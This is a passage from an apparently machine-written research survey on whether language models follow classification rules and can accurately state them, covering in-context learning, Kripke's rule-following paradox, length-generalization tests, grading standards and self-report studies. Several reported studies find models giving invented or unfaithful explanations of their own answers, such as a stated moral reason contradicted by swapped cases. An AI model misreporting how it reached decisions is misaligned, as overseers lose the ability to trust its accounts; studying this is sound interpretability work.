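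*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (De Wynter, 2025, revised 2026) is one of the largest studies of this kind and uses such baselines. It covers four language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE), with 1.89 million predictions for each. Eight of the nine tasks require a yes or no. For example, the model decides whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of zeros, or whether a string contains "abcabb". The prompts had between 0 and 100 examples. De Wynter mislabeled 5% of the data to guard against memorized answers, so a model that had learned a task perfectly would be expected to score 95%.

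Five tasks had baselines, and the table shows the best score for each:

| Task | Average of the language models | Best language model | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of zeros | 80% | 90% | 95% (small neural network) |
| Contains "abcabb" | 94% | 96% | 87% (nearest neighbor) |
| Second half reverses the first | 61% | 77% | 72% (nearest neighbor) |
| Stack operations give the stated result | 73% | 92% | 72% (nearest neighbor) |
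| Vending machine balance is correct | 81% | 94% | 84% (decision tree) |

A nearest-neighbor classifier reaches 87% on "contains 'abcabb'" without looking for "abcabb", so a score of 87% is not good evidence that a model follows the rule. The language models' 94% is much better evidence, since it is well above this baseline and close to the ceiling. On reversed strings, the language models' average score is below what similarity alone achieves.

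These baselines are hard to match, however, because they learned from 2,000 examples while the language models had at most 100. The comparison therefore doesn't reliably show which method learns better. To check a particular classifier, a researcher should give the baseline the same examples the classifier had.

De Wynter also tested the models on data that differed more and more from the examples. For the reversal task, the average string grew from 86 characters to 567. For counting zeros, the strings stayed about the same length and only the pattern of zeros and ones changed. Accuracy fell with every main type of prompt, and it fell about three times as steeply when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering as when the prompt contained only examples. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a real form of learning but not a robust one, because the models rely too much on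 regularities in the particular examples they see.

That conclusion needs some qualification. De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors, and when those answers are excluded, the steep decline for written reasoning is hard to see. Some of the decline may be a failure to format answers. The baselines also got worse on shifted data, except at counting zeros, so a decline is not unique to language models. All four models are now old, and the study excluded reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. De Wynter expects those to do better but to remain brittle.

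### Kripke's argument

So far the difficulty has been practical, because there are always more rival rules than tests. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke argued for a stronger claim, based on his interpretation of a paradox in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) quotes Wittgenstein's statement of the paradox, that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any course of action can be made to agree with the rule.

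*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) gives a version of Kripke's example. A person who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her earlier sums fit both functions, so the skeptic argues that nothing about her past use of "plus" makes 125 the right answer rather than 5. The skeptic is claiming that her past behavior does not determine which rule she followed, which is a stronger claim than that an observer cannot tell.

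One reply is that she was always disposed to answer 125, even before anyone asked. Barman and colleagues answer that the skeptic can also ask what makes this a disposition to add, rather than to "quadd", beyond the cases so far. Another reply is that learners favor some rules over others, and might favor addition because it is simpler. Barman and colleagues accept that a built-in preference can lead a model to a particular rule, but deny that it gives the model a general ability to follow rules.

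Kripke answered that a community decides what counts as correct by correcting its members. *Machines of Meaning* also appeals to shared norms. Barman and colleagues object that a language model is tested only against a fixed list of past judgments, with nobody to correct it. They add that a shared practice would not explain what enables anyone to follow it.

Part of the problem disappears when a researcher tests a classifier, because she has written down the rule r, which determines the correct label for any new input. She still has to find out whether the classifier will keep matching r on inputs unlike those she has tried.

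### Extending the range

Barman and colleagues turn this into a test by keeping the rule fixed and making the inputs larger. They expect a system that has the rule to get worse gradually, as memory or precision runs out. They expect a system that has only learned regularities of its training data to fail abruptly, soon after the inputs become larger than those in the data.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned small models on addition with numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer numbers:

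| Model | Longest numbers in training | Within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with digit positions marked | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Lucie-7B would have scored 98.6% on an ordinary test, which would have suggested that it could add. The last two rows show that the collapse in accuracy depends partly on how the model represents numbers. Marking each digit's position gives the model no information about how to carry, yet it raised accuracy on the longest numbers from zero to about a third.

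These models had to learn addition from examples, but in other experiments Barman and colleagues put the rule in the prompt. They asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive, and told it to assume that they were, read from left to right, and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. The instructions helped on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. This is the reverse of an articulation gap, because the model could almost certainly state the rule, which was in its prompt, but did not follow it on long sequences.

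Barman and colleagues also gave models a step-by-step procedure for addition and tested them on 100 problems at each length. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% to 39% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 82% to 0%. Even a system that follows the rule should do somewhat worse on longer sums, because they have more steps where it can make a mistake. If errors occur independently and at a constant rate per digit, 90% accuracy at 5 digits becomes 0.9⁷, or about 48%, at 35. Qwen's 39% is not far below that, and with only 100 problems the difference could be chance. The same calculation gives about 25% for Llama, so its score of zero needs another explanation. It may have lost track of long numbers, or it may never have had a procedure that extends to them. The researchers acknowledge that longer numbers test both abilities at once.

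When Qwen added five-digit numbers, only 24 of its 90 correct sums came with a correct written record of the procedure. In one case, it wrote a zero for every digit of the result and then gave the right total. Qwen's sums on short numbers match addition well, but it evidently found most of its answers without carrying out the procedure in the prompt. A researcher who reports that a model "follows the rule" should say whether she means that its answers match the rule or that it carries out the procedure. The second claim needs causal evidence from inside the model.

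The same discrepancy appears in yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Barman and colleagues gave models rules for solving geometry problems, such as a test for whether three points lie on a line, and checked their working as well as their answers. OLMo-2-32B answered 57% of the problems correctly but had sound working for only 18%. Llama-3.1-70B answered 80% correctly and had sound working for 69%.

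The researchers describe these experiments as deliberately narrow. The models are small or at least a year old, and they turned off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. But the method does not depend on the models, and it suits many of the rules in this field. For example, the rule "contains a digit" can be tested on strings of five, fifty and five hundred words.

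### Claims about a stated range

Kripke's argument casts doubt on claims about every possible input, but a claim about a stated range can still be tested. "Plus" and "quus" give the same results for numbers below 57, so someone who claims only that a model adds such numbers correctly doesn't need to choose between them.

If the range is small enough, a researcher can test the classifier on every input. The larger version of Liu and colleagues' artificial world, for example, has eight attributes with three levels each, which allows only 3⁸ = 6,561 inputs. If the classifier's labels all matched r, it would follow r on that range in the behavioral sense, and any remaining rival rules would differ from r only in wording or outside the range.

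There are 10¹⁵ strings of five words from a list of a thousand, too many to test them all, so the researcher has to rely on samples. Her claim should give the range of strings it covers, a bound on the error rate within that range, and the rival rules that her separating inputs have excluded. A wider range requires more tests. To get the 1.5% bound separately for each of ten kinds of string, she needs 200 tests without an error on each kind, or 2,000 in all. If she is testing many rules at once, she also needs stricter bounds, since some classifiers will pass by luck.

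A claim that the classifier follows a rule within a certain range can be true even if the range is arbitrary and people will use the classifier outside it. Those concerns are a good reason to choose a wide range. The same range should apply when judging the classifier's own statement of its rule. If a model gives its rule as "contains the word 'lizard'", and its labels depart from this only on made-up words that the researcher excluded from the start, the statement is correct for the range she tested.

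## Asking for the rule and grading the answer

Once a researcher has shown that a classifier follows a rule over some range of inputs, she can ask it what the rule is. The answer depends on how and when she asks, and whether it passes can depend on the grading standard.

### The form of the answer

An open question with a free-text answer demands the most of the model, which has to produce the rule without help. It also leaves the most room for dispute over grading. If a model answers "usually has a number near the start", the grader has to decide what that implies for a string with a digit in third place. A model may also give a wrong answer because it worded the rule badly, even though it could have applied the rule correctly.

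Multiple choice removes the problem of wording, but the options give the model information. If the labeled examples are still in the prompt, the model can check each option against them and reject the ones that don't fit. A correct choice shows that the model can recognize the rule, which is easier than finding it, as GPT-4's scores on ArticulateRules showed.

A researcher can also ask the model for a short program that takes an input and returns a label. She can run the program on as many inputs as she likes, and nobody has to interpret it. But a model may fail because it programs badly, and a program that just lists every example with its label can pass without containing a rule. Limiting the program's length or testing it on new inputs prevents this.

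Numeric weights suit classifiers that trade features off against each other, such as a model that balances rent against floor space when it recommends apartments. The models that Atkinson and colleagues fine-tuned gave their answers as weights. But weights can't express some rules. Suppose a model labels colored shapes by "circle or blue, but not both". Let c be 1 for a circle and b be 1 for a blue object, with each 0 otherwise, and let the stated weights imply the label True whenever w₁c + w₂b is above a threshold t. A green circle must be True, so w₁ > t. A blue triangle must be True, so w₂ > t. A green triangle must be False, so t ≥ 0. Then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, and the blue circle comes out True when it should be False. No weights on these two features can express the rule, so a model that followed it perfectly would still have to give a wrong answer when asked for weights.

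### When to ask, and in which context

If a model states its rule and then labels new inputs in the same reply, it can label them by applying the rule it has just written. Close agreement between the stated rule and the labels then shows that the model can follow its own instructions, but not how it labels inputs when nobody asks for a rule. If the model labels the inputs first, it can read its own labels and describe their pattern, as any observer could.

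Separate contexts avoid both problems. The researcher gives two copies of the model the same examples, then asks one copy for labels and the other for the rule. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for agents that operate computers and robots. It puts the question about the rule in a separate branch of the conversation, after the agent has watched a demonstration and before it acts, so the agent that does the task never sees the answer.

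If the examples fit two rules, or if the model's output varies from run to run, the copy that classifies and the copy that states the rule may settle on different rules, and the mismatch will look like an articulation gap. Running each question on several copies shows how much of the mismatch is ordinary variation. Even in a separate context, the copy that states the rule can infer it afresh if the examples are still in its prompt.

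She also has to decide whether the model may reason in writing before it answers. A model that reasons first often states a rule before it labels, even if nobody asked for one. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on nine datasets where a model must infer a pattern from a few examples. Direct answers were correct about 5 percentage points more often than answers given after written reasoning.

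Zheng and colleagues' results for MiniSCAN, a dataset of translations that follow the rules of a small artificial language, suggest that the models' written reasoning did not always produce their answers. With written reasoning, the models got 16.65% of the cases right. They could both infer the correct pattern and apply it when the researchers supplied it in only 5.32% of cases. At least two thirds of the right answers therefore did not come from inferring the pattern and then applying it. The researchers conclude that the models also recognized patterns implicitly, and that this often led to a right answer despite faulty reasoning.

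Written reasoning probably improves the model's statement of the rule, since the model can test a guess against the examples and revise it. The improved statement is good evidence of what the model can work out from the examples, but weaker evidence of what it was already using to label them.

### Five standards of grading

Loo and colleagues' test with colored shapes is small enough that every standard can be computed. The objects come in three sizes, three colors (blue, green and yellow) and three shapes (circle, rectangle and triangle), which makes 27 kinds. One rule was "circle implies blue", meaning that circles must be blue and all other shapes are acceptable. GPT-4's final statement of this rule was "rectangle or triangle".

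| Objects | Kinds | Circle implies blue | Rectangle or triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circles | 3 | True | False |
| Green and yellow circles | 6 | False | False |
| Rectangles and triangles | 18 | True | True |

The statement differs from the rule on the three kinds of blue circle and agrees on the other 24. Two classifiers could both give this statement even if one labels objects by the statement and the other by the true rule.

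| Standard | What the grader compares | Classifier that follows its statement | Classifier that follows the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the intended rule | Meaning of the statement and of the rule | Fails | Fails |
| Equivalence on all inputs | Labels from the statement and from the rule | Fails (24 of 27) | Fails (24 of 27) |
| Fit to the examples | Labels from the statement and the labels already shown | 93% | 93% |
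| Consistency | Labels from the statement and the classifier's own labels | 27 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Reproduction by a second model | The second model's labels, given only the statement, and the classifier's own | 27 of 27 | 24 of 27 |

The last row assumes that the second model applies the statement correctly. The first three standards don't use the classifier's own labels, so they cannot distinguish the two classifiers. The first classifier fails to match the intended rule because it learned the wrong one, but it reported that rule accurately, so it has perfect consistency and no articulation gap. The second learned the right rule and misreported it. Its consistency is still 24 out of 27, or 89%, which could pass for a good score, but it would be zero on a test of blue circles alone.

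Each standard has weaknesses. A grader who compares meanings may reject an odd but correct statement, such as "blue or (yellow or green circle)" for "circle or blue". Whether two rules are equivalent depends on the range of inputs. GPT-4 stated "circle and not blue" as "(green or yellow) circle", which is right for these 27 kinds of object but would be wrong if someone added a red circle. Fit to the examples depends on which examples came up. The 93% figure means only about five of the roughly 75 objects in the list were blue circles, whereas a random list would contain about eight.

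### A second model as the reader

A program can apply a rule like "rectangle or triangle" to any object, but many statements are too imprecise to turn into a program. A second model can read such a statement and predict the classifier's labels. Because it may predict some labels from common sense alone, the researcher needs to measure its accuracy both with and without the statement.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this method to grade explanations of single decisions. A model reads a case, such as a description of a patient, then answers yes or no and explains its answer. A second model sees the case, the answer and a similar case that differs in one or two features. It predicts how the first model will answer the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. If its accuracy is a₀ without the explanation and a₁ with it, the score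 is

(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A rise from 70% to 80% accuracy gives a score of one third.

The scores ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Explanations that a different model wrote for the same answer scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower on average, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an observer lacks, but most of the benefit came from information that another model could also provide.

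About 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on which model gave them, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men, when swerving would have killed four women. Its stated reason was a preference for not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Even a perfect explanation cannot score 100% if the model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this limited Qwen3-32B to 78%, and its actual score was 36%. Consistency scores are limited in the same way, so a researcher should measure how often a classifier gives the same answer when a question is repeated before blaming a low score on its stated rule.

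Results were less encouraging in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), where explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predicting models. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The choice of tasks may explain the difference from the earlier result. The choice of predictor also matters, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same before-and-after method to compare stated feature weights with explanations in prose.

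These studies grade explanations of one decision at a time. A rule for a whole task is easier to grade this way, because the second model needs only the stated rule and the new inputs. If the rule is arbitrary, like "contains a digit", the second model also cannot use common sense to predict the labels.

### GPT-4 on 112 logical rules

Loo and colleagues took their 112 rules from a 2016 experiment that Steven Piantadosi and colleagues ran with people. Thirty-four are propositional, meaning that an object's label depends only on its own size, color and shape, as in "blue or small". The other 78 are first-order, meaning that the label may also depend on the other objects shown with it, as in "the only blue object" or "same color as another object".

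For each rule, GPT-4 labeled 25 sets of one to five objects, about 75 objects in all, and received the correct labels after each set. The researchers ran the task twice in April 2024. In one run GPT-4 only labeled the objects, and in the other it also described the rule before labeling each set. The second run produced 850 statements for the propositional rules and 1,950 for the first-order rules.

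GPT-3.5 translated the statements into Python code. The researchers then checked and corrected the code for every propositional rule and for a random sample of 16 first-order rules. Late accuracy in this table is accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when the model had already seen most of the evidence.

| Measure | Propositional rules | First-order rules |
|---|---|---|
| Late accuracy, labels only | 98.7% | 73.7% |
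| Late accuracy, rule stated first | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| Late accuracy of people | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| Labels that match the stated rule | 96.3% | 95.5% (sample) |
| Average fit of statements to earlier labels | 90.1% | 76.6% (sample) |
| Final statements equivalent to the true rule | 44.1% | 0% |

GPT-4's 44.1% is 15 of the 34 rules. A conventional program that searches for logical rules and fits human behavior well found an equivalent for 82.4% of them. GPT-4's figure may be slightly too high, because Loo and colleagues counted a final statement as equivalent if it fit every label shown so far. A random list of that length would miss one or two of the 27 kinds of object on average, and a statement could be wrong about those and still pass.

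GPT-4 labeled accurately on propositional rules even though most of its final statements of the rules were wrong, because a wrong statement often gives the right label. For the rule "circle and blue", GPT-4's final statement was "large and blue", which gives a different label for only four kinds of object.

Rules with "one or the other, but not both" were an exception, and all three in the published examples have poor statements. Two of them are the same rule in different words, since "circle or not blue, but not both" and "not exactly one of circle and blue" give identical labels for every object. GPT-4 stated the first as "not (medium blue) and not (large blue)", which fit 74% of the labels, and the second as "green or (triangle)", which fit 53%. Neither statement resembles the rule or the other statement, so GPT-4 seems to have been describing chance patterns in the objects it was shown.

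With first-order rules, GPT-4's final statements listed combinations of features and never mentioned the other objects in the set, although it had been told in the prompt that the rule might involve them. For "same color as another object", it gave a list that began with large circles and medium triangles and fit 39% of the labels. For "the unique object that is a blue circle", it gave "small blue circle", which fit 98%, no doubt because few objects were True under either description, and a wrong rule can fit most examples when one label is rare.

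These first-order results are mostly failures of learning. GPT-4's labels were also well below human accuracy, and they matched its stated rules about 95% of the time. Of the four combinations, GPT-4 fits the one in which a model neither follows the true rule nor states it.

### Whether the statement and the labels have a common source

Loo and colleagues argue that the simplest explanation for such high consistency is that the stated rules and the labels come from a common representation. But their prompt told GPT-4 to describe the rule before labeling the objects, so the model may have applied the rule it had just written. That explanation is at least as simple, and it would make consistency high whatever had determined the labels in the other run.

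The published figures allow a rough check. Loo and colleagues print 13 of the final propositional statements. Seven are not equivalent to the true rule, and they fit 95%, 93%, 85%, 74%, 71%, 70% and 53% of the earlier labels. If GPT-4 had labeled by these seven statements and made no mistakes on the other 27 rules, its average accuracy would have been about 95.3%. Its late accuracy was 98.7% when it only labeled, so on at least some of these rules it probably labeled better than its statement would have allowed. When it stated the rule first, its accuracy was 93.4%, roughly what labeling by such statements would produce.

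The check is imprecise because the fits cover all the earlier objects, while the accuracies cover only the last quarter. GPT-4's outputs are also partly random, so it might have written a better statement on another attempt. Still, the figures are evidence against a common source, and they suggest a possible articulation gap in the 2024 version of GPT-4, most plausibly on the "but not both" rules.

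In MiniSCAN, models often gave answers that did not follow from the patterns they had written, so a model does not automatically apply a rule it has stated. But "rectangle or triangle" is far easier to apply than the rules of an artificial language, and GPT-4 may have applied it without trouble.

Loo and colleagues reran GPT-4 in March 2025 with a prompt that also asked for the rule first. Its late accuracy on propositional rules was 98.7%, so stating the rule may not reduce accuracy at all. The original drop amounts to about 33 labels out of 630, and three or four rules labeled at chance would be enough to cause it. But OpenAI had apparently changed the model between the runs, and the new prompt also encouraged it to guess, so the two runs are not directly comparable.

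A better experiment would get the labels and the statement of the rule from separate copies of the model. Another option is to plant a false statement of the rule at the start of the model's reply. If the model then follows the planted rule as faithfully as its own, high consistency shows only that it applies whatever rule appears there. If its labels depart from the planted rule but match its own statements, it becomes much more plausible that the labels and statements have a common source.

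### Rule statements in Hero's Journey

*Hero's Journey* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) asks for the rule in a separate prompt, so the answer cannot influence play. In each game, the player has to defeat a guardian after reading accounts of earlier victories. In four of the eight tasks, the guardian's class and role determine which weapon works. In the other four, they determine an extra step, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon.

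The model describes the rule in free text, and a judge, Qwen3.5-27B, gives the description 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it captures the rule's structure. The judge agreed with two human annotators about as closely as they agreed with each other. The score for play is the share of games won multiplied by an efficiency term, (n/t − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of attempts needed to try every option and t is the number the player needed. The efficiency term is 1 for a win on the first attempt and 1/3 for a win on the second attempt when n is 4.

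These are averages over the eight tasks, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Player | Play | Rule statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.64 | 0.71 |

People scored higher for their statements of the rule than for their play, whereas every model scored higher for its play. People lost points in play through typing errors and a little experimenting after they had understood the rule. The human figures are rough because there were only seven participants, each of whom attempted at most one version of each task.

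The overall rank correlation between the models' two scores is 0.54. It is 0.72 on the weapon tasks but only 0.36 on the tasks with an extra step, where it could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The overall figure is lower than the 0.85 for people partly because 20 of the 48 model-task pairs have a statement score of exactly zero, so that score can't rank them against each other. The correlation also mixes strong and weak models, so a model that is better at everything will raise it even if its statements have no connection with how it plays.

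Some individual scores are exceptions, in both directions. In one task, class determines the weapon unless the guardian has a particular role, which always requires the same weapon. Gemini showed the pattern of an articulation gap on this task. It scored 0.60 for play, where trying the four weapons in random order would score only about 0.36, but zero for its statements. In another task, class determines the extra step and role determines whether it comes before or after the purchase. On that task, GPT-OSS scored 0.42 for its statements but 0.03 for play.

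The wording of the question may partly explain the low statement scores on the extra-step tasks. The published prompt asks which item each guardian needs, but the hidden rule in those tasks concerns a step. If the researchers used the same wording for every task, some models may have answered the question as written and received no credit.

### Agents that identify a rule and fail to carry it out

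ICLWorld contains 160 tasks with invented rules, 110 on a computer and 50 with a simulated robot. An agent might have to rewrite customer messages with the first letter in lower case and the rest in capitals, or load colored blocks into a box in a certain order. Each task has three versions with the same goal but different rules. Without being told the rule, the three models tested completed at most 8% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks.

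Liu and colleagues tested the agents' grasp of the rules on 54 of the tasks, using all three versions and demonstrating each rule by video. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models in the study, answered nearly every multiple-choice question about the rule correctly:

| | Runs | Rule question correct | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer tasks | 111 | 108 (97.3%) | 64 (57.7%) |
| Robot tasks | 51 | 50 (98.0%) | 10 (19.6%) |

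A smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, got all 51 robot questions right and completed 3 of the tasks. This is the reverse of an articulation gap, though the multiple-choice questions tested only whether the agents could pick the rule from a list, not whether they could write it down.

Most of the robot failures probably come from difficulty handling objects and have little to do with rules. In one run, GPT-6 Astra identified the correct order for four blocks and began with the right one, but the block did not settle into its place in the box. The agent tried repeatedly to pick it up again, then gave up and reported that it could not correct the block's position. It gave up in about three quarters of its failed robot runs, which suggests that it usually detected that the task was unfinished.

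The computer tasks are closer to classification, but in many of them applying the rule is only part of a longer task that can fail for other reasons. When GPT-6 Astra failed a computer task in the main experiment, it earned partial credit about 27% of the time for applying the rule correctly to some items or in the relevant step. In the remaining failures, it may have misapplied the rule or never reached the step where the rule mattered.

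In one task, which is almost pure classification, the agent labels programming problems by difficulty. Agents followed rules based on the number of examples shown on the screen more often than a rule based on whether the problem's ID number was odd or even. All of these rules are simple to state and carry out, so the difference probably comes from the agents' expectations about what makes a problem difficult.

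## Testing rules learned in training

In most tests so far, including those of fine-tuned GPT-3, the labeled examples were still in the prompt when the researcher asked the model for the rule. A harder test is to fine-tune a model on thousands of labeled inputs, then ask for the rule in a new conversation that contains none of them.

Fine-tuning a model on labels does little to prepare it to explain how it chooses them. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the correct label more likely, whether or not the model could describe what it is doing. The model may therefore learn a procedure that produces the right labels but has no influence on what it writes when asked to explain them.

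Even in a fresh context, the model may use shortcuts to find a rule. It may guess a rule because it is a common one, or it may recall some of its training examples and work out a rule from them, much as it would from examples in a prompt.

### Functions learned from single examples

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, reported the first clear success. They fine-tuned a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on 19 simple functions of whole numbers, such as x + 14 and x mod 2. Two of them, "x is at least 3" and "x is even", are classification rules in the strict sense, because they return True or False. Each function had a meaningless six-letter name, and no training example defined it. A typical example was a few lines of Python that applied one function to one number between −99 and 98, followed by the result.

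The training set had 96,000 examples. About half were of this simple kind. The rest combined functions or added numbers to their outputs, but used only eight of the 19 functions. Each function appeared with each number about 13 times, so a model could have memorized a table of results, which would give correct outputs within the range without containing a definition of any function.

In a new conversation, the researchers gave the model a function's name and asked for a line of Python that computes it. A program ran the answer on a range of inputs, so any correct code passed. As a baseline, they counted how often the model gave the same definition when they asked about a different function. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would be right about 5% of the time.

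Across ten fine-tuned models, GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions at least some of the time. On average, it was right about 65% of the time for x − 1 but never for x + 5, where it often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. Those answers have the right form, but x + 2 and x + 5 differ on every input, so such a statement has zero consistency. The model also did poorly on functions that both multiply and add, such as 3x + 2. Models trained on a separate set of functions did well even on x + 883, so large numbers were not the obstacle. Treutlein and colleagues could not explain why the results for x − 1 and x + 5 differed, but they suggest that the other functions in the set may have interfered, or that the difference is partly noise.

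The names may have made the task easier by giving the model a label for each rule. In a variant without names, each training document showed three inputs and their outputs from one of two functions, such as x − 1 and 3x. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When they had to pick the two functions from a list of five, they beat the baseline but did poorly. Most classifiers are closer to this variant, because their training data seldom names the rule.

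Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 training documents at a time in the prompt and asked the same questions without allowing written reasoning. GPT-3.5 did worse this way than after fine-tuning. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a fresh context is the harder test, because the fine-tuned models had about 5,000 relevant examples for each question about a function, and the researchers had chosen tasks that would show what fine-tuning can do. The comparison is more useful as evidence about recall. If GPT-3.5 could seldom work out a function from examples it could read, the fine-tuned version is unlikely to have done so from examples it had to remember, so it probably learned something like the definition during training.

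### Right answers with wrong explanations

The functions in that experiment take one step. Emil Ryd's *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* tests rules with hidden intermediate steps, and the results are mostly negative. Ryd fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. There were four tasks:

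| Task | What the model had to produce |
|---|---|
| Sorting | A list of four to eight numbers in increasing order |
| Table lookup | The color that belongs to a pair of symbols |
| Hot Square Capture | A good move in a new game on a 4×4 board |
| Chess | The first move of a puzzle's solution |

The table lookup has a step that is not in the instructions. Suppose the first table in the prompt gives α = 9 and β = 4, and the second gives 5 = green. The correct answer for α and β is "green", because 9 − 4 = 5. Both tables change with every example, so the model cannot memorize the answers. It has to find the two numbers in the first table, subtract the smaller from the larger, and look up the result in the second.

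In Hot Square Capture, each player has one piece, which moves one square up, down or sideways. A piece can capture only from a "hot" square, and the hot squares form a checkerboard pattern. The game was new, so the models could not have learned its rules beforehand.

Ryd asked the models to justify their answers and, except in chess, to state the rules in a separate conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the replies against the correct rules. Accuracy rose on all four tasks during training, but the explanations for the two board games did not improve. The models typically invented reasons. One said that a move depends on whether the square between the two pieces is hot. The models could state a correct rule only for sorting, and even then they sometimes said they had sorted alphabetically.

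A variant of the lookup task shows how such a test can mislead. Ryd trained a model to add the two numbers, and it then stated the rule correctly a substantial share of the time. But Ryd found that the model had guessed addition about as often before training, so its correct statements were not evidence that it had access to what it had learned. The same doubt applies to sorting, since increasing order is the first guess most people would make.

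In another experiment, Ryd let both models reason freely in writing before each move in Hot Square Capture and trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers without prescribing the reasoning. Both learned to play, but neither could state the rules. Llama gave wrong ones, and gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know the game.

One reader objected that both models were small and not trained to reason. Ryd answered that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, but the point about size stands. Another commenter suggested that the models failed because the rule did not fit a familiar kind of character. A model trained to choose risky bets can describe itself as risk-seeking, which is a familiar character, but no familiar character converts symbols into numbers and subtracts them. The model may therefore learn the procedure only as a pattern that its self-description does not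 include.

A more serious objection, which Ryd also raises, is that the training was narrow. The models often did notably worse when the task changed slightly, such as when they had to insert a new number into a sorted list. They may therefore not have followed the rules in enough cases to show an articulation gap. Hot Square Capture has only 480 positions, few enough to memorize, and a model that has memorized moves has no capture rule to report. The lookup task is the best candidate for a real gap, because Ryd tested the models on tables they had not seen.

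### Preferences with hidden weights

A researcher has to find out what a model learned before checking whether its report is accurate. For example, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on simulated flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and the models learned to predict heads more than 90% of the time. A model that answered "90%" would be wrong about the coin even though it described its own predictions correctly.

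Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, measured what the model had learned separately from what they had tried to teach it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to make choices for 100 fictional agents. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two condos, which differed in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. For each agent, a program drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of the i-th attribute for the two options, adjusted to a common scale, and wᵢ is its weight, the agent prefers A when

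w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + w₅(a₅ − b₅) > 0.

This is a classification rule with two labels, "A" and "B". The models saw 50 choices by each agent but never the weights. Because the weights were random, common sense could not help the models guess them. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers then gave the models new choices and used a statistical method, logistic regression, to estimate the weights behind their answers. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

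| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the choices and intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights behind the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reports from the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported weights and weights behind the choices, after training to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models, which had not learned these preferences, could hardly predict them, so the fine-tuned models must have relied on something they acquired in fine-tuning.

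A correlation implies a rough consistency score. If the differences between options are spread evenly in all directions, two sets of weights with correlation ρ lead to the same choice with a probability of about 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. At GPT-4o's correlation of 0.54, someone predicting its choices from its own report would be right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the standards for a stated rule, this is still an articulation gap, though a partial one.

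Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the weights, giving them the correct weights for 50 of the agents as examples and testing them on the other 50. They repeated the process with the two halves exchanged. For agents whose weights the model had never seen written down, GPT-4o's correlation rose to 0.74, or about 77% on the rough conversion. The highest correlation researchers have found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

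The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had put into them. When the models chose for 100 new agents using only their existing beliefs about such characters, the match between reports and choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the results for random weights, because GPT-4o's idea of which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer comes from common sense, and another model with the same common sense might describe it equally well.

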